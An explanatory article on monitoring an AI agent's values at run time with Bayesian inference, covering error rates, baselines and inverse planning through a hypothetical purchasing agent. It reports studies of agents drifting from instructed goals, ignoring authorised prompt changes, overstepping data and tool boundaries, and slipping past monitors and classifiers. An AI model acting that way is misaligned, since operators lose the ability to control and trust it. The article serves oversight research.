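# Monitoring an AI agent's values at run time with probabilistic inference: accuracy, false alarms and limits

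## What a value monitor estimates and how its errors are counted

Runtime value monitoring means estimating, while an AI agent works, which objective it is pursuing and whether that objective has changed. An agent here is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system, that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Developers test agents before release, but those tests can miss changes that happen later. During a long run, the agent's context fills with its own earlier work and with other people's documents and messages, and in experiments such material has led some agents away from their goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents resist direct pressure well but often drift when given a transcript in which a weaker agent has drifted.

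In a hypothetical example, the operator of a manufacturing company's purchasing agent has told it to prefer low-emission suppliers. Each order has two offers, one with low emissions and one with a lower list price. If the agent keeps its goal, it picks the low-emission offer 90% of the time, and stock or delivery dates leave it little choice on the other orders. If it has come to minimise cost instead, it picks the low-emission offer 40% of the time, because discounts and shipping sometimes make that offer cheaper overall. A single choice of the lower-priced offer is compatible with either goal, so the monitor has to estimate which goal produced the whole run of choices.

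### Value state, instructed goal and professed values

The value state is the set of weights that an agent's behaviour currently gives to competing objectives, here emissions and cost. It is hidden, so a monitor can only estimate it. Using the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take the same stance in *Technical Report*, an early study of agents that lose their goal. They treat the agent as if it had goals because that helps to predict its behaviour, but make no claims about its internal states.

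The instructed goal is the objective that a developer, operator or user has given the agent. The agent's value state can move away from this goal while the system prompt still states it word for word. The training objective is what the developer's training process rewarded, such as the approval of human raters. Training ends before the agent starts work, but the habits it leaves compete with instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three coding models rules that favoured one value over another. The models were more likely to break a rule that ran against security or privacy than one that protected them. Saebo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of value hierarchies that the models learned in training.

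One could also ask the model what it values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. A stated preference is a principle the model gives in reply to a general question, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its choices across concrete scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that choices in that design had no consequences for the model, and requires its twenty models to carry out the tasks they choose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises earlier work that found substantial gaps between what models say they value and what they do, and that a model's apparent consistency depends strongly on how the researcher elicits the answers.

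Self-reports can still be useful evidence. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run which goal they were following, the models whose actions had drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. An answer such as "I prefer low-emission suppliers" is therefore a proxy signal, meaning anything observable that serves as evidence about the value state. Its strength as evidence depends on how often a drifted agent would give the same answer.

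### What counts as drift

Drift is a change in the value state, sudden or gradual, that no authorised instruction called for. The change need not be for the worse. In one test by Saebo and colleagues, the agent was under a rule to write passwords directly into source code, and it drifted by refusing, although most security engineers would forbid the practice. This still counts as drift because the agent's choices had come to favour something other than what the operator had asked for.

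A monitor can mistake incompetence for drift. Suppose the purchasing agent can no longer open the emissions database and picks offers at random. It now picks the cheap offer half the time, which is far closer to a cost-minimiser's 60% than to the 10% of an agent that keeps its goal, so a monitor with only those two hypotheses will eventually report drift. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two by running a model repeatedly on the same task and splitting its error into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which scatters from run to run. A cost-minimiser errs consistently towards the cheap offer, while a guesser's errors scatter. The method needs repeated runs of the same task, which are easy to get in a laboratory but hard to get from a live agent that places each order once.

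*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of what other researchers score as goal drift. In "binding drift", the agent still has the intention but applies it to the wrong object. For example, the purchasing agent might still seek low emissions but attach the figures to the wrong supplier. In "commitment drift", the intention is absent from the later context. Only commitment drift resembles a change of value state, and a single aggregate score cannot separate the two.

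A single bad action differs from a changed objective. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that has a weekly grocery budget and orders an expensive blender. The order is a single action outside the agent's scope if the agent otherwise still buys groceries within budget, but part of a new objective if the agent has given up groceries for general shopping. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so the monitor needs the surrounding orders to distinguish them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift emerges gradually from steps that each look plausible, so there may be no single action that stands out as bad.

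Some changes in an agent's choices are authorised. If the head of purchasing writes that cost comes first until the end of the quarter, the agent will pick cheap options much more often, but its values will not have drifted. If the agent obeys the same sentence on a supplier's web page, the change is unauthorised. The wording alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the paper by Siu and colleagues, one author went through all 45 injection tasks in two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, where planted text tries to redirect an agent. For every task, the author could construct a routine situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. A monitor of values therefore needs a record of who instructed the agent and when, as well as what the agent did.

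### From signal to human review

A value monitor follows the same steps as the monitors engineers used for hidden states long before language-model agents existed. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft on final approach whose sensors report, with some error, where a maintenance vehicle is. The monitor turns the readings into a belief, that is, a probability for each possible position. It then weights each probability by how dangerous that position is and compares the total with a threshold. For a value monitor, the signal is the order record, the evidence is what that record implies about each objective, and the belief is the resulting probability of drift. The monitor raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold.

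Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the last step for deployed language models as

τ = the first step t at which W(t) > b,

where W(t) is a statistic computed from all the scores so far, b is a threshold set to limit false alarms, and τ is the alarm time. After an alarm the operator may recalibrate, fall back to a safer system, audit, suspend a feature or call in a person. In the purchasing case a reviewer would read the recent orders and ask whether anyone had changed the instructions.

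The step from evidence to belief is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a probability of 1%. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the agent has drifted, divided by its probability if it has not. A drifted purchasing agent makes a cheap pick 60% of the time and an undrifted one 10% of the time, so a cheap pick has a likelihood ratio of 60/10 = 6. A low-emission pick has 40/90, or about 0.44, and counts as evidence against drift.

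Suppose the operator gives drift a probability of 1% before the first order. One cheap pick moves the odds from 1:99 to 6:99, a posterior probability of 5.7%. A second raises it to 27% and a third to 69%. If the agent then makes a low-emission pick, the probability falls to 49%. It takes a little over two low-emission picks to cancel one cheap pick. The agent that guesses at random therefore ends up under suspicion, because each pair of one cheap and one low-emission pick multiplies the odds of drift by about 2.7.

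Multiplying the ratios assumes that the picks are independent once the objective is fixed, which is a strong assumption for language models. Xie argues that their interactions form a dependent process, in which each prompt, answer and piece of feedback affects what follows. If three cheap picks all result from one misread price list, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and a monitor that multiplies by 6 for each pick will be overconfident.

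### The measures of error

One simple rule is to group the orders into batches of ten and flag any batch with four or more cheap picks. The true-positive rate is the share of drift cases that the monitor flags. A cost-minimising agent makes at least four cheap picks in ten about 94.5% of the time, so the rule catches about 94.5% of drifted batches and misses the rest. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without drift that the monitor flags, which is 1.3% here.

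Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and it depends on how common drift is. If 100 batches in 10,000 come from a drifted agent, the rule produces about 95 true alarms and 127 false ones, a precision of 43%. If only 10 of the 10,000 do, precision falls to about 7%, even though both of the rule's error rates are unchanged.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores cases at random and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. The purchasing monitor has an AUROC of 0.75 for a single order and about 0.995 for a batch of ten. AUROC is calculated without choosing an alarm threshold, so it does not by itself determine how many false alarms an operator would get.

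Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of drift and the alarm. If the agent starts prioritizing cost at order 41 and the alarm comes at order 46, the delay is five orders.

A result is hard to judge from any one of these numbers. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a check that compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, and of the 218 cases of corruption that it did catch, it caught 215 within one step of onset. But it caught only 46% of the corruption that the test injected, and missed the rest. Somebody who read the first two figures would think the problem solved. (Zero in 1,825 is itself compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.16%, at the usual 95% confidence.)

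### What published monitors label

To compute any of these rates, researchers must know which cases are positive, but they can't check an agent's values directly. They therefore label something easier to check, and their published error rates measure how often the monitor gets that label wrong.

Task failure is a common label for monitors to predict. Dubey counts loops, cascading tool errors, fabricated results and absorbed corruption as failures, along with drift from the goal. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the odds-form updating described above, with a likelihood ratio for each new piece of reasoning, to estimate whether the model will eventually succeed. Task failure is a poor proxy for a change in values. A purchasing agent that has switched to prioritising cost can complete every order on time and never fail. Agents also fail for many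 other reasons. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed episodes. In 25 of them the agent had replaced a documented rule with one of its own, which at least resembles a changed objective, but in 24 its behaviour had collapsed.

Xie lists refusal behaviour among the things worth monitoring, but it is also only an indirect measure of an agent's values. The refusal rate can shift because users start asking for riskier things or because the developer updates a policy. It would also miss the purchasing agent's drift, because that agent never refuses anything.

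Obedience to an injected goal is closer to what a value monitor estimates, because a foreign objective has displaced the user's. *Get my drift?* (2024) defines "task drift" as deviation from the user's instruction caused by instructions in outside data. It detects this drift by comparing the model's internal activations before and after it processes that data, with an AUROC close to perfect. But the positive cases all contain a planted instruction, and an agent that gradually gives more weight to cost over the course of two hundred orders may never have read one.

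The most widely used label in practice is whether a tool call is harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it is now on by default for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its authority. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, which are overeagerness, an honest mistake, an injected instruction, or a goal of the model's own. The classifier blocks the action whatever the reason. This is sensible for preventing damage, but it means that the 17% measures misses among overeager actions and is very weak evidence about agents with changed values. The classifier would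 also let the purchasing agent through, since buying the cheaper of two legitimate offers harms nobody.

Some labels use the word "drift" but are still far from measuring the agent's value state. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives a stored memory four scores for its effect on the agent, one of which concerns the task, and labels the memory as drift if any score is positive. Of these studies, the one by Saebo and colleagues probably comes closest to measuring values, because its rules force the agent to choose between two named values. Its label is still based on a text pattern in the code, such as whether a password appears. A second language model, which looked only for deliberate violations, sometimes disagreed with the pattern, so some of the violations may be plain failures to follow the rule. The researchers counted refusals as neither violations nor compliance.

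The term "alignment monitoring" can be even more misleading. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) work in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run. In *Alignment Monitoring*, they use the term for checking how well a probabilistic model fits the system it describes. Their monitor scores how well the model predicts the system's next state. Suppose an engineer's model gives the purchasing agent a 40% chance of choosing the low-emission offer. If the agent chooses it 40% of the time, the model and the agent are well aligned in this sense, even though the agent has abandoned its goal.

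## Setting the baseline and the kinds of drift to look for

The purchasing monitor's calculations use two assumed rates of cheap picks, 10% for an agent that keeps its goal and 60% for a cost-minimiser. The operator of a real agent has to estimate the first rate from a period when somebody checked the agent's work, and has to guess the second. Before starting the monitor, the operator also needs a list of permitted changes and some idea of how soon drift might begin.

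### How much an undrifted agent varies

An agent's behavior can vary widely between runs even when nothing about the agent has changed. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran one unaltered financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria flipped between pass and fail, and the cost of a single question could be 0.16 to 5.43 times what it had been in the run before. For three companies, the agent read a filing from the wrong fiscal period in some runs but not in others. If the baseline had been set from the best run alone, the worst run would have looked like a sharp decline. These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show how much an agent's priorities vary, but a baseline for its choices should also allow for variation between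 runs.

The size of the sample matters as much. Suppose the operator checks 50 orders from a trial period and finds five cheap picks. The best estimate of the cheap-pick rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With 20 cheap picks in 200 orders, the interval narrows to about 7% to 15%. The batch rule (four or more cheap picks in ten) has a false-positive rate of 1.3% if the true rate is 10% and 5% if it is 15%, so sampling error alone could give the operator nearly four times as many false alarms as planned.

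*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial institutions, sets four conditions for a baseline. The trial prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases. The spread of the recorded runs must stay under a ceiling. The riskiest class of agent needs at least 500 runs, and people must read at least 10% of the runs and mark the reasoning as acceptable. The paper's simulation also shows how easily an operator can underestimate normal variation. It compared the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100 live runs. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by splitting the baseline into two halves of 250, the monitor flagged sound agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250.

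A method that takes less work uses the agent's own first steps as the baseline. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses the first 20 interactions. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated people with assigned values, uses the first two conversations. Under its stricter scoring, the share of personas that drifted ranged from 1.9% with GPT-4o to 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. Such a baseline reveals only what changes after it. *MemeEconomy* (2026) fitted a straight line to agents' harm rates over successive rounds, for 20 combinations of model and condition. The median slope was below 0.02 per round, and most slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers take this as support for the view that the agents settle on a harmful policy at the outset. That reading is uncertain, since a slope of 0.02 adds 20 percentage points over ten rounds. But if it is right,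 a monitor that learned its baseline from the first few rounds would treat the harmful policy as normal. Someone also has to compare the baseline with the instruction and decide, for example, whether 45 low-emission picks in 50 is what "prefer low-emission suppliers" meant.

### Which changes are permitted

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no criterion for goal drift, and that an agent's freedom to adapt its subgoals blurs the line between adaptation and drift. An operator can at least write down the outer limits. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define an agent's boundary as

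B = (D, T, S, H),

where D is the data it may read, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may persist. An action outside any of the four is a violation. The purchasing agent might have permission to read supplier catalogues and the emissions database, use the ordering tool, buy what the factory has requested, and stop when it has placed the orders.

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, with no attacker involved, on 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the boundary. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without a violation. The researchers built the tasks to tempt the agents, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. People who audited 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in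 only 70% of them, so faulty tasks may account for some of the violations.

The baseline has to record how the agent should choose among permitted actions, because boundaries alone do not define drift. A purchasing agent that has come to minimise cost may stay inside all four limits, buying requested goods from listed suppliers with the right tool. An agent can also cross a boundary without drifting. The most common violation in these tests was collecting too much data early on, and an agent that does so from its first step has not changed.

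When somebody authorises a change, the baseline has to change on the same date. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested models that had been told to maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. A monitor with the old baseline would have flagged the models that followed the new instruction and passed those that ignored it. If the head of purchasing puts cost first until the end of the quarter, the expected rate of cheap picks should rise from 10% to 60% for that period and then return to 10%.

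Narayanan and Nagaraj would enforce this with a register of approved system prompts. The system compares a fingerprint of the running prompt with the registered one at every use, and suspends the agent if they differ. They would also suspend the agent whenever the provider updates the underlying model, and build a new baseline before the agent returns to work. This takes time and effort, but a new model may reason and choose differently while pursuing the same goal, and a monitor using the old baseline could wrongly flag this as drift.

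### Measuring preferences with pairwise choices

Order records only cover the trade-offs that happen to come up. An operator can fill the gaps by asking the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits such answers with a random-utility model, which allows for inconsistent choices. Each outcome o has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the draws are independent, the probability that the model prefers x to y is

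P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of means fits well, so the quality of the fit also measures how coherent the preferences are.

If the purchasing agent chooses the low-emission offer in 90% of repeated trials, the two utilities are 1.28 standard deviations apart, because Φ(1.28) is 0.9. If the share falls to 40%, the gap becomes −0.25. The same scale works for other trade-offs, such as emissions against delivery time.

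This takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times, for 102,960 queries. *Utility Engineering* describes a sampling procedure that is more accurate than random sampling for the same number of queries. Even so, the method is better suited to setting an initial baseline and making occasional checks than to monitoring every step of a run.

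A common objection is that the answers vary with wording. A model might choose an option because it comes first, or respond differently to "saves money" and "cuts costs". Saebo and colleagues report that, in earlier work, leading models seem to share core values but follow them inconsistently across contexts. Such variation is less of a problem for monitoring than for measuring the model's true values, because a constant wording effect cancels out when the operator compares answers to the same questions at two dates. It doesn't cancel out if the agent's growing context changes how the model responds to a phrase. Asking each question in several wordings and in both orders would show how much the result depends on phrasing, but would multiply the number of queries.

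The operator also has to put the questions to a copy of the model that carries the agent's whole current context. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so a fresh copy with an empty context should give much the same answers on the last day as on the first, even if the working agent has drifted.

### Drift in a stock-trading simulation

In the experiment by Arike and colleagues, the agent managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt gave it one of two goals, either minimising the emissions of the companies it held or maximising profit. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so money invested for one could not serve the other. In some runs the agent received news reports and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch. In others it was instructed to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return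 to minimising emissions.

The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier holdings. They scored drift through action as

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies when the agent has to return from a temporary goal and should sell what it bought for it:

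drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline),

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal. Both scores count as zero if the difference is negative. Random variation can therefore only add to the average, and an erratic agent that has not drifted will still get a score above zero.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal, nearly eliminated this drift. That prompt did not prevent drift when the agent had to return from a temporary goal, and agents drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude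 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly, through inaction. Its action score was zero in all 240 of these runs, including some with a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. A monitor that checks only new orders would miss this. For example, the purchasing agent could choose the low-emission offer every time and still let a standing contract with a high-emission supplier renew.

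To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. They conclude that agents tend to imitate the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, the purchasing agent is especially likely to drift at the end of a cost-first quarter, when its context is full of cheap picks that were correct at the time.

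*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the pressure test with profit as the goal. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to that goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Some of this improvement may come from the prompt, which the researchers had made more explicit. In a related test, GPT-5 mini kept to the goal consistently with the new prompt but not with the old one.

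The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second simulation, where the agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well from the same kind of handover. How much drift an agent inherits therefore depends on the task as well as the model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare later models because it is too simple to test them.

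### Coding agents under value conflict

Saebo and colleagues tested coding agents on the more realistic work of adding features to small software projects. The rules set utility against privacy (whether to export user records in full or anonymised), convenience against security (whether to write passwords into the code) and efficiency against security (whether to reuse an earlier login check or repeat it). The researchers tested each pair in both directions, with and without comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did ten runs per condition, with twelve tasks in each run.

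Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often anonymised records when the rule told them not to, and left out passwords when the rule told them to include them. They rarely broke the opposite rules. Only GPT-5 mini drifted clearly when efficiency conflicted with security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the general pattern, because its clearest deliberate violations went against privacy, exporting full records despite a rule to anonymise them.

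Violations also tended to increase as the context filled. GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule on the first task but broke it in every run by the ninth, so a check of only the first few tasks would have passed the model. The tasks were in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. However, the pressure accumulated along with the context, and the experiment does not fully separate their effects.

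### Choosing alternatives and a speed of drift

These results suggest that operators should expect a model to drift towards whatever its training favoured. In the stock-trading simulation, models told to pursue profit drifted further towards cutting emissions than models told to cut emissions drifted towards profit, though Arike and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models' preferences or from differences in the persuasive texts. A purchasing agent told to put cost first may therefore need watching at least as closely as one told to prefer low emissions.

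A monitor that tests only for a large change can also miss a smaller one. Suppose the agent comes to give cost somewhat more weight and now makes a cheap pick on 25% of orders, but the monitor's only alternative is an agent that does so on 60%. Three quarters of the picks are still low-emission, and together they are stronger evidence against drift than the cheap picks are for it. The monitor's calculated odds of drift therefore fall on average, as they do whenever the true rate of cheap picks is below about 31%.

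Adding a hypothesis with a 25% rate solves this, but detection is slow. If the initial probability of drift is 1%, it would take about 50 orders on average for that hypothesis to become as probable as no drift. For full drift to a 60% rate, it would take about six.

Drift can also happen in a single step. Agents with long histories periodically summarise or delete earlier material to save space, which engineers call compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that compaction can drop standing instructions that agents had reliably obeyed when they could see them. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms, and a preference for low-emission suppliers is an organisational policy. Keeping the rules outside the summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, though Chen also reports cases where this fails. The operator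 can log each compaction, so the monitor can assume a higher hazard rate (the probability that drift begins at a given step) just afterwards.

None of these experiments provides a hazard rate for ordinary work, because they apply deliberate pressure. The longest stock-trading runs also lasted little more than 70 steps, while *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in an agent's persona, uses coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps.

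### Injected and simulated drift

Rath reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, which would correspond to a constant hazard rate of about 0.95% per interaction. But the figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows in which the simulation's own parameters supplied the ground truth, so it reflects Rath's assumptions about agents. The method of measurement may also have affected it. Rath calculates a stability index over windows of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the drift onsets came by interaction 52. If the index needs a full window, those workflows were counted as drifting almost as soon as it could be calculated.

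Rath also compared simulated workflows with low and high index scores. Between the two groups, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and human interventions roughly tripled. The intervention comparison is partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the index's twelve components.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026) nevertheless use these figures as evidence about real agents. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, they argue that agents without adaptive oversight cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They cite the 42% drop and the median of 73 under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", although their text says that Rath simulated the workflows.

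Artificial drift can make a monitor look better than it is. Narayanan and Nagaraj report that their monitor separated ten sound agents from seven drifted ones without error. Each "agent" was a set of random vectors standing in for the text of its reasoning, and no language model was run. To simulate drift, the researchers added a sideways shift of 0.60 to vectors of length 1. The drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, and the sound ones scored no more than 0.9 times the threshold. With so few agents and one random seed, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% and the miss rate as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

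A smaller shift would have been much harder to detect. The monitor measures cosine distance, which for small shifts grows roughly with the square of the shift. A shift of 0.10 would add only about 0.005 to the distance, and the thresholds are 0.020 to 0.054, so the monitor would probably miss most such cases. The purchasing monitor has the same problem. Its batch rule catches 94.5% of batches from an agent that makes cheap picks 60% of the time, but only 22% from one that makes them 25% of the time. A developer who tests the rule only at the 60% rate will report a detection rate of 94.5%.

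A better test would use drift that a language model produces. The operator could give a copy of the purchasing agent a transcript in which a weaker agent gradually moves to cheap suppliers, as *Inherited Goal Drift* did with stock trades, then run the monitor on the copy's orders. This would still be drift under laboratory conditions, but its size and timing would come from the agent's behaviour rather than from a number the tester chose.

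## Inferring an objective from an agent's actions

The 10% and 60% rates hold only while the purchasing agent's orders resemble those of the trial period. Bayesian inverse planning replaces fixed rates with a model of how an agent with a given goal would choose, so a monitor can also interpret actions in situations the trial didn't cover. Cognitive scientists developed much of this method to explain how people guess each other's goals. Most of the tests described here use mazes and puzzles rather than language-model agents.

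### From goals to choice probabilities

A monitor that uses inverse planning lists the goals the agent might have and calculates the value of each available action for each goal. It converts those values into the probability that an agent with a given goal would choose each action. It then multiplies the probability it assigns to each goal by the probabilities of the observed actions under that goal.

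Let Q_g(s, a) be the value, including later consequences, of action a in situation s to an agent with goal g. Suppose a low-emission supplier has stock for only one more order, and the alternative for tomorrow's order is far more polluting than the alternative for today's. An agent that wants low emissions may use the alternative today and save the low-emission stock for tomorrow. A monitor that compared only today's two offers would count this as evidence of drift.

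The softmax rule turns the values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β, the rationality coefficient, expresses how reliably the agent picks the best action for its goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. With two offers, only the difference in value matters:

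P(low-emission) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ΔQ)),

where ΔQ is the value of the low-emission offer minus that of the cheap one. With β = 1, a difference of 2.2 gives the 90% of an agent that keeps its goal, and a difference of −0.4 gives the 40% of a cost-minimiser. (The model of pairwise preferences in *Utility Engineering* put the same percentages at 1.28 and −0.25, because it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.)

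If the goal is fixed, the posterior is

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Suppose the operator gives "minimises cost" a prior of 1%, and the agent's first four picks are cheap, cheap, low-emission and cheap. The likelihood ratios multiply to 96 (6 × 6 × 4/9 × 6), which raises the probability that the agent minimises cost to 49%. Three cheap picks followed by a low-emission one give the same figure, because the order of the picks does not matter when the goal cannot change during the run.

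Giving every cheap pick a likelihood ratio of 6 wastes information, because the monitor can also see the two offers. Suppose a cost-minimiser takes the offer with the lower total cost 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2, and the offer with the lower list price also has the lower total cost on 63% of orders. The cost-minimiser still picks the lower list price 60% of the time overall. But the likelihood ratio is now 8.8 for a cheap pick that saves money and only 1.2 for one that costs more after shipping.

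This extra detail helps most with the broken agent that guesses at random. The monitor can include random choice as a hypothesis, with β = 0. If it only counts cheap picks, it has to distinguish a cost-minimiser's rate of 60% from a guesser's 50%. A cost-minimiser would then need to place about 115 orders on average before the odds against guessing reached 10 to 1. If the monitor checks each pick against total cost, about seven orders are enough.

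### Setting the rationality coefficient

An agent's behaviour alone does not reveal β when its goal is unknown, because doubling β and halving every difference in value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration task in which the objective is known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used four known objectives and asked for feedback five times under each. They were studying robots that learn from people, but an operator could do much the same by telling a copy of the purchasing agent to minimise cost and recording its choices. That would replace the guessed 60% with a measured rate, although an agent told to minimise cost may do so more consistently than one that has drifted into it.

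A wrong β can reverse the monitor's conclusion. Given the four picks above and the same differences in value, the probability that the agent is a cost-minimiser is 6% if the monitor sets β to 0.5, 49% if it sets β to 1, and 99.8% if it sets β to 2. Setting β to 2 assumes that an undrifted agent almost never errs, so a cheap pick counts as strong evidence of drift. One undrifted agent in a hundred starts with two cheap picks, which at that setting would already bring the probability to 97%.

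Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry. In their simulations, overestimating β led to poor estimates of the objective, while underestimating it did much less harm. They also proved that when somebody makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring on the low side, but a monitor that does so takes longer to detect drift. If the true β is 1 but the monitor uses 0.5, a cost-minimiser would need about 17 orders on average, instead of about six, to become as probable as an undrifted agent.

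The softmax rule treats an agent's mistakes as random, but they may follow a pattern. Suppose the catalogue lists the cheapest offers first and the agent tends to take the first entry. It might then choose the cheap offer on 35% of orders while still preferring low emissions. That is above the 31% at which the odds of drift begin to rise, so if the monitor models the habit as noise, its estimated probability of drift will keep rising as orders accumulate.

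*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured this effect in simulated decision-makers with controlled biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. Modelling a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could produce a worse estimate of its objective than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. With the right model of the bias, however, most kinds of biased behaviour could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake at once. Even a model with the right type of bias but slightly wrong parameters did better than one that assumed noise. An operator who finds such a habit in the trial period should therefore add it to the model. The addition can be as simple as a term for an offer's position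 in the list.

### Following plans that go wrong

Computing Q exactly can require finding the best plan from every possible situation for every goal on the list, which is impractical outside small problems. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which assumes that the agent plans only part of the way ahead. In this model, the agent searches for a plan until it has examined a random number of possible states, then commits to a partial plan towards a promising state. It searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

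The monitor represents its belief as a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each new observation, SIPS extends any plan that does not yet cover the current step. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that particle's plan. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

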